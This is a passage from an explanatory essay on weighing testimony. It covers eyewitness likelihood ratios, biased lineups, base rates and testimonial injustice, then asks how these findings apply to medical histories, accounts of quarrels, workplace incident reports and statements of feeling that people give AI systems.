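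Agreement between independent witnesses also raises the credence that each of them is honest. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, shows this with witnesses who report the colour of balls from a box and may be lying. In its example, a second report of white raises the probability that the first witness told the truth from 85% to 95%. This extra support disappears if the second witness was only repeating the first.

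Witnesses' reports can be correlated even if the witnesses have never met, because the same flawed procedure can bias them all. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate the effect if 1% of lineups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. In the other lineups, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, one identification raises the credence that the suspect is guilty to 79%. Three unanimous identifications raise it to 94%, but more unanimous identifications lower it, and with ten it is only 59%.

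Ten witnesses who each recognise a culprit about half the time would all pick him in only about one in 700 fair lineups. In a biased lineup, they would all pick him about a third of the time, so unanimity is evidence of bias. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that every lineup is either perfectly fair or severely biased and that the same bias affects all the witnesses. If witnesses had seen the culprit so well that 95% would recognise him, ten identifications in a row would not be unusual. The calculation is a good reason to look for something that agreeing witnesses have in common, such as a photograph in the news, but not to distrust agreement in general.

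### Can anyone supply the numbers?

Nobody knows the right numbers to use in these calculations for a real report. Researchers have measured how often witnesses say "certain" in laboratories, but not in a particular police station after a particular remark. Grünwald and Halpern add that people sometimes can't list the possible histories, let alone assign them probabilities. A tool that gave a credence of 76% on this basis would seem far more exact than it was.

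Researchers can estimate some of the numbers. Cohen and colleagues tested the statistical model behind the 35% estimate for Houston on more than 10,000 identification decisions from experiments. They hid which suspects were guilty and checked whether the model could recover the share who were. It worked well when the lineups were fair and witnesses expressed different levels of confidence. It worked badly when the fillers were a poor match or when the innocent suspect looked more familiar than the guilty one. The method is therefore least dependable for departments that run poor lineups, which are the ones that most need checking.

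Even when nobody can estimate the numbers, the rule limits what a listener can reasonably think. Anyone who gives a witness's "certain" the same credence whether it came before or after praise is assuming that praise doesn't change the likelihood ratio, and the feedback experiments show that it usually does. Leaving out the numbers only makes such assumptions harder to notice. So the objection counts against reporting a precise credence, but not against lowering one's credence after contamination. An AI system could give a range and name the fact that would narrow it most, such as whether the witness had already seen the suspect's photograph.

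### Base rates and fairness to individuals

A different objection is that a person should not suffer because of statistics about other people. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) discusses an American case in which a Mrs Smith sued a bus company after a bus made her swerve. The court decided that a mere probability that the bus belonged to the company was not enough. The paper replies that eyewitness evidence is also probabilistic, since someone who saw the bus could have been mistaken about whose it was.

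The reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. If another company's bus had been on the road, an eyewitness would probably have given a different report, but the statistics about local buses would have been the same. Similarly, a suspect in Houston starts with a 35% probability of guilt whatever he did that day. It seems unfair to hold that probability against him, and it would be worse to use the crime rate of his neighbourhood or ethnic group.

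However, ignoring base rates can also be unfair to innocent suspects. Someone who applies the 97% figure to every confident identification assumes a base rate of 50%. In a department where the base rate is 20%, 11 in every 100 suspects whom witnesses confidently identify are innocent, not 3.

Keeping the two parts of the rule separate could reduce the conflict. An expert or an AI system could state only the likelihood ratio of the report, and the court could set the prior odds from the other evidence about this suspect. That would also stop anyone from counting the same evidence twice, once in the base rate and once at the trial. Wells and colleagues ask whether the police should need reasonable suspicion before putting someone in a lineup. That requirement would raise the base rate through evidence about the individual, which is much easier to defend than a statistic about other people.

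### When doubt wrongs the speaker

Low credence can also harm the person who makes the report. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker of *Against Gullibility*) called it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. If the police disbelieve a woman because of her accent, they wrong her even if the case later goes her way, because they have failed to treat her as someone who can know things and pass them on.

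The likelihood-ratio rule doesn't justify doubting a speaker because of her accent, since an accent doesn't make her report any less probable if it is true or more probable if it is false. But the rule can't stop a prejudiced listener from putting the prejudice into the numbers by assuming, without evidence, that people like her often make things up. An AI system that learned its likelihoods from past police decisions might do the same. Adjusting for how someone asked the questions is safer, because the adjustment depends on the questioner's conduct and applies equally to every speaker questioned the same way.

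Lackey argues in *Eyewitness testimony and epistemic agency* (2022) that lineups and interrogations often extract testimony through manipulation, deception or coercion, and that a court also wrongs the witness when it gives that testimony more credibility than it deserves. Lackey calls this agential testimonial injustice, because the process bypasses or exploits the witness's own judgement. If Lackey is right, believing everyone would not prevent injustice to witnesses. How often this injustice happens is open to dispute, since blatantly suggestive questions seem to be rare, though subtler influence, such as a remark after an identification, may be more common.

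Her argument doesn't remove the harm to honest speakers. In the worked example, an accurate witness loses 25 percentage points of credence because of an officer's remark, though she did nothing wrong and may have been certain all along. A listener can soften the effect by explaining that the doubt concerns the procedure, and by looking for a record of what the witness said before the remark.

Sometimes no earlier record exists. In the McMartin preschool case in California in the 1980s, interviewers praised children who reported abuse and scolded those who did not. Wright and colleagues recount that when one child didn't remember a game called "Naked Movie Star", the interviewer answered that everybody remembered it. Many children then said that they had been abused, and the case ended without a conviction. Under such questioning, children would have said much the same whether or not anything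 had happened, so the likelihood ratio of their reports was close to 1. This doesn't imply that any of them lied. If one of them really had been abused, the interviewers had made that child's report almost worthless as evidence.

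## Do findings about crime witnesses apply to other reports people give AI systems?

Few people ask an AI system to judge a lineup. More often, they describe symptoms, complain about a partner or manager, report an accident at work, or say how they feel. Like witness reports, most of these depend on memory, but they lack several things that make lineup results easy to interpret.

In a police lineup, a witness chooses from a fixed set of answers, and choosing a filler, someone known to be innocent, exposes a guess. Police can also record the witness's first test, and in experiments the researchers know who did it. Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel can say anything and has probably already told a friend, and no researcher knows what happened. A medical questionnaire could imitate fillers by listing a disease that doesn't exist, but a free conversation has no equivalent.

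Reports people give AI systems also raise problems that are rarer at a lineup. The speaker often wants something, such as sympathy or a sick note, and gives only one side of the story. The speaker also chooses what to mention, whereas a lineup witness responds to faces the police selected.

### Medical histories

*Comparison of health measures between survey self-reports and electronic health records* (Carey, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checked the medical histories reported by 116,288 people who had left the American military against their health records. Surveys had asked them whether a doctor or other health professional had told them they had any of 39 conditions. For most conditions, surveys and records agreed more than 90% of the time about who did not have the condition (negative agreement). Agreement about who did have it (positive agreement) ranged from 6.4% to 56.3%.

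Positive agreement is twice the number of people who have the condition in both sources, divided by the number who report it plus the number who have it in their records. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 60 report a disease, 140 have it in their records, and 40 of these are the same people. Positive agreement is then 80 ÷ 200, or 40%. Negative agreement is 93%, mainly because most people neither have the disease nor report it. Two thirds of the reports match a record, but only 29% of the patients with a record report the disease. If 140 patients reported the disease and 60 had it in their records, with the same 40 in both, positive agreement would still be 40%, so it can't show whether people report too much or too little.

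Medical records are also an imperfect standard. They can miss treatment at another clinic, and in the main analysis a single diagnostic code anywhere in the file counted as a case. Carey and colleagues found mental health conditions more often in the records, and short-lived conditions such as bladder infections more often in the survey answers. People who didn't report a mental health diagnosis may have chosen not to disclose it, or their doctor may never have told them about it.

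Other studies separate the two kinds of error. *Validation of self-reported morbidities in the Korean Atomic Bomb Survivor Cohort* checked people's reports against insurance claims and a cancer registry. Depending on the disease, between 25% and 86% of the people who had it reported it. For every disease, more than 80% of the people who did not have it correctly did not report it. By the likelihood-ratio rule, if a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease that 86% of people with it report, not mentioning it lowers the chance to between 12% and 15%. If only 25% of people with the disease report it, the chance falls only to between 43% and 48%. When a patient doesn't mention a disease, a chatbot can therefore learn a lot or almost nothing, depending on the disease.

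When patients report an illness, they are usually right. *Epidemiologic Questionnaire (EPI-Q)* found a documented cancer diagnosis for 96.7% of the 1,850 people who reported having had cancer. Accuracy seems lower for some other conditions. *The reliability of medical illness reporting in a randomized clinical trial* found no supporting test, examination or medication for 14% of the reports of high blood pressure and 19% of the reports of an earlier loss of blood flow to the optic nerve of the other eye.

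Some omissions are deliberate. For *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed two samples totaling 4,510 American adults. Most said they had withheld relevant information from a clinician, many because they did not want the clinician to judge them. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, apparently based on the same samples, looked at people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Of these people, 40% in one sample and 47.5% in the other had hidden at least one of those experiences from a clinician. Both papers were about clinicians, and people may be more open with a chatbot.

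People also leave things out when they have little reason to hide them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the United Kingdom assessed written medical scenarios as if they were facing them at home, most with a chatbot's help. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. Forgetting was probably not the main cause, since the scenario was in writing. Users may not have known which symptoms mattered.

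### How the question changes the answer

The wording of a doctor's or chatbot's question can affect how much a patient says. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 20 American family doctors and 224 patients, who listed their concerns before the visit. After hearing the main concern, some doctors asked "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" and others replaced "something" with "anything". Compared with ordinary visits, asking with "something" eliminated 78% of the concerns that would have gone unaddressed, while asking with "anything" made no clear difference. The proposed reason is that "any" usually goes with negative statements ("I don't have any pain"), so it may invite a no.

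A British study that recruited 320 patients did not find the same effect. *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018) reports no apparent difference between asking about "some other concerns" and "any other concerns". However, only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to, so a better question could have helped very few of them. It is therefore unclear how much the choice between "some" and "any" matters. Asking about further concerns early did not noticeably lengthen the visits.

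Wording can also change what people say about their own past. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an unpublished study in which interviewers asked 40 people about their headaches. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those who heard "occasionally" instead of "frequently" reported 0.7. The interviewers also asked how many other headache products people had tried. The average answer was 3.3 when they offered "1? 2? 3?" as examples and 5.2 when they offered "1? 5? 10?"

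Nobody checked how many headaches these people really had, but at least one group's average must have been wrong unless the two groups happened to differ greatly. The study was small, though later survey research is consistent with its result. Schwarz and Hippler (1990) write in *Response alternatives* that the choice and order of the answers offered can greatly influence survey results. A chatbot that asks "How often do you get these headaches, every day?" could therefore get a higher number than one that asks "How many headaches did you have last week?"

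### Accounts of a quarrel

An account of a quarrel is mostly an account of a conversation, and researchers can check such an account against a recording. In *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), 20 groups of three people held five-minute conversations in pairs while the third person played computer chess nearby. After a 20-minute video, all three wrote down everything they could remember of the conversations. Leaving aside comments and inferences, 95% of the ideas they wrote down were accurate. Speakers recalled 30% of the ideas they had expressed, their partners 23%, and the chess player 12%.

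The high accuracy and low completeness resemble what Diamond and his colleagues found for the art tour. They mean that two honest people will give very different accounts. The counts in the study imply that only about 44% of what one partner recalled also appeared in the other's account. After a week the overlap is even smaller. In *Memcons*, only 4.7% of the details of a conversation were recalled by both partners. So if a husband doesn't mention something his wife describes, that is weak evidence that either is lying.

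The 95% figure measures memory for the gist, since a recalled idea counted as correct if it had the same general meaning. In a dispute, the exact words may matter. A manager who said "I'll try to get you the promotion" did not promise it, but an employee could easily remember it as a promise. Duke, Lee and Pager argue in a law article that testimony about conversations is more likely to be wrong than eyewitness testimony, and that jurors are more likely to believe it. The experiment doesn't refute this, because the participants were chatting about music and television and had no reason to favour one version.

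Disagreement alone doesn't seem to make people remember less. Humphreys (2003) had 144 pairs of people hold five-minute conversations, some harmonious and some not, and found no significant difference in how much they recalled. But taking a side does change what people tell. In the three studies reported in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) asked people to read a story while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retell it. Both groups distorted the story about equally, and more than a control group did. In particular, they left out facts that did not suit them. Those who identified with the perpetrator added mitigating circumstances, while those who identified with the victim stressed how serious the offence was and played down anything good the perpetrator had done.

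A person describing a conflict can mislead a chatbot by leaving out the other person's side, even if every sentence is true. Checking the accuracy of each detail, as eyewitness researchers do, would not reveal the omission. The chatbot would need to ask what the other person would say, and even then it would get only the user's version.

Motive can also distort the details people report. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, people reported the returns on their trades first from memory and then from their account statements. On average, the remembered returns were 4.4 percentage points higher. The standard deviation was 20.3 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one investor's error.

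### Workplace incident reports

An employee reporting an accident is more like a crime witness than a patient is, because the employee and the witness each describe a single, often sudden event. In *A comparison of recall methods for high-stress critical incidents in police training*, researchers filmed officers in scripted scenarios and checked their accounts against the footage. After a stressful scenario, officers gave more peripheral detail in a structured interview than in a written statement, with median scores of 6 and 3. After a calm one, the medians were 10.75 and 7, a difference that could be due to chance. The test statistics imply that each comparison included only about 20 people, too few to show that interviews help only after stress. The results do suggest that an AI system could get more detail about an accident by asking structured questions than by providing a blank form.

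People can report simple, recent actions very accurately. In *A method for remotely measuring physical function in large epidemiologic cohorts*, 134 people counted how many times they stood up from a chair during a test and uploaded a video of it. They reported an average of 14.1 stands, the videos showed 13.9, and the correlation between the two counts was 0.97. These people knew their count could be checked, but the 1,717 participants who sent no video reported about the same number. An employee explaining why a machine failed has a much harder task and may also fear blame.

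Many employees never file a report. In *Survey on the implementation of the Occupational Health and Safety Act*, 77% of participants at a Johannesburg hospital said people rarely or never reported incidents in their area. *Swedish national survey on MR safety compared with CT* looked at hospitals where at least one member of the scanning staff had described a safety incident. Among their colleagues, 69% of MRI staff and 83% of CT staff knew of no such incident. An AI system that estimates accident rates from the reports it receives will therefore probably underestimate them, even if every report is accurate.

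### Statements about a present feeling

When someone tells a chatbot "my head hurts" or "I feel lonely", no camera could have recorded the pain or the loneliness. Many philosophers think speakers have a special authority over such statements. A patient feels her headache, while her doctor has to infer it from what she says and does. It also seems impossible to be wrong about a headache in the way a witness can be wrong about a face, because something that feels exactly like a headache is one.

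The best-known psychological case for doubt comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 article on what people can know about their own minds. In one of their experiments, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they gave other reasons, apparently in good faith, and didn't mention its position. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely answering a question about oneself without access to the real answer. Research on "choice blindness", described in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, has also found that people can fail to notice when they receive an outcome they didn't choose.

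These experiments are about the causes of a choice, not present feelings. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson made this distinction themselves, writing that the ordinary person "knows what his current sensations are". So they would doubt "I'm sad because of my job" much more than "I'm sad". The question may also have contributed to the shoppers' mistake. Someone asked why she chose one of four identical things may feel she has to give a reason, much as a witness who can't say "don't know" has to guess.

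Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, think that people know more about their reasons than Nisbett and Wilson allowed. Their participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes or two films that differed in nine respects, such as size or plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each respect. For each person, the researchers correlated the reported weights with the weights that best explained the choices. These correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

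Participants might have worked this out by looking back at their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them to guess the weights accurately. On average, these observers' guesses correlated with the weights at only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants therefore probably knew something that observers could not infer from the choices. But some participants did worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained who would do well.

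Both sets of findings can be correct. The shoppers missed an influence that nobody would think of as a reason, while Morris and colleagues gave people a list of the relevant features and asked how much each had mattered. A user who says she turned down a job because of the commute may well know how much the commute mattered to her, but she is less likely to know whether the order of a website's job listings affected her.

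In a 2008 article, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong even about what they are feeling or seeing now. In one of his examples, he reflects honestly and denies being angry about having to do the dishes, but his wife can see the anger in his face. People also tend to believe they see a wide area in sharp detail, until they hold a playing card out to one side and find they can't tell which card it is.

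One reply is that these are hard cases, because describing the edges of one's vision takes skill that noticing a headache doesn't, and anger can show in the face before it becomes a clear feeling. Another is that nobody can prove the wife right without at some point relying on what people say they feel when they look like that. This also weakens the defence of authority, because it leaves no independent way to show that the husband is right. On balance, a chatbot has good reason to accept a sincere report of a simple sensation, somewhat less reason to accept the exact name a person gives to an emotion, and least reason to accept the person's explanation of it. Sincerity is a separate question, because someone who knows exactly how she feels can still say "I'm fine" when she isn't. In the survey of hidden threats, more than a third of people who had been suicidal had kept it from a clinician.

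### What contamination means for a feeling

A questioner who convinces a witness that a black car was blue makes the report less accurate but does not change the car. A chatbot that suggests a feeling to someone may change the feeling as well as the report. Suppose a woman describes a meeting, the chatbot replies "You must be furious", and she agrees. She may only have borrowed the chatbot's word. She may have become furious because of the reply, in which case her report is true but describes a feeling the chatbot helped cause. Or she may now believe she was furious during the meeting, when she was only embarrassed. This last case is closest to the misinformation effect, because she misremembers an earlier feeling. Whether the second case counts as contamination depends on whether the listener wants to know how she feels now or how she felt before the chatbot replied.

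Researchers who study past feelings usually have to compare a later report with an earlier one, since they can't check either against the feeling. In *Attachment Working Models Twist Memories of Relationship Events*, couples discussed a conflict on video and rated their own behaviour, then tried to remember it a week later. People who tend to avoid closeness and had been fairly distressed during the discussion remembered being less supportive than they had first reported. Less avoidant people remembered being more supportive. Comparing the two self-ratings shows that the reports changed but not which was more accurate, though memory had less time to change before the first.

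A changed report can even reflect better understanding. *Myths of trauma memory* cites research by Clancy on people who were sexually abused as children, many of whom began to feel traumatised only when they were old enough to understand what had happened. If one of them says "it was terrifying", they may be wrong about how it felt at the time. It would be a mistake to call this change contamination, if that means a loss of accuracy, and a worse mistake to treat it as evidence that the abuse did not happen.

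### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main findings about witnesses by how well they apply to other reports.

| Finding about witnesses | Evidence or reason | Use outside lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Free accounts are mostly accurate but incomplete | Recorded conversations and the art tour | Direct support |
| Wording changes answers | Headache question and survey research | Direct support |
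| An early account helps people report more later | Notes made after a conversation | Direct support |
| Approval makes people surer | People infer their past certainty from what they now believe | Plausible |
| People who have talked are not independent sources | Anyone can adopt another person's details | Plausible |
| Confidence indicates accuracy | Stronger memories usually feel stronger | Plausible for memory errors only |
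| Police should test a witness only once per suspect | A lineup makes the suspect's face familiar | Lineups only |
| Confident suspect identifications are about 97% accurate | Depends on fillers, fair procedure and the base rate | Lineups only |

The support for early accounts comes from *Memcons*, in which one person in each pair made notes soon after the conversation and a week later recalled more of it than the other person did, though not more accurately. The notes contained only 24% of the ideas expressed, according to Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023). A diary entry that doesn't mention a promise is therefore weak evidence that nobody made one.

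A person's confidence is probably a much weaker sign of accuracy when an error doesn't come from a weak memory. A patient who misunderstood her doctor may clearly remember what she thought he said, and someone who has told his side of a quarrel for years may no longer doubt it.

The rule about testing a witness's memory only once could do harm if applied outside lineups. A second open question may bring out something new, as it did for some of the users who had left symptoms out of their first message to a chatbot, and it doesn't carry the lineup's risk of making an innocent person's face more familiar.

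The accuracy rates are the least transferable findings. The share of cancer reports that matched a record (96.7%) is only coincidentally close to the accuracy rate for confident identifications (97%). The cancer figure covers everyone who reported cancer, however sure they were, and depends on how common cancer is among one health system's patients. The identification figure covers only highly confident witnesses and leaves out those who picked a filler. Neither can be used to estimate how likely it is that a manager promised a promotion. To estimate that, researchers would need recordings of meetings in which some managers made such a promise and others did not, along with employees' later accounts of what they had heard.
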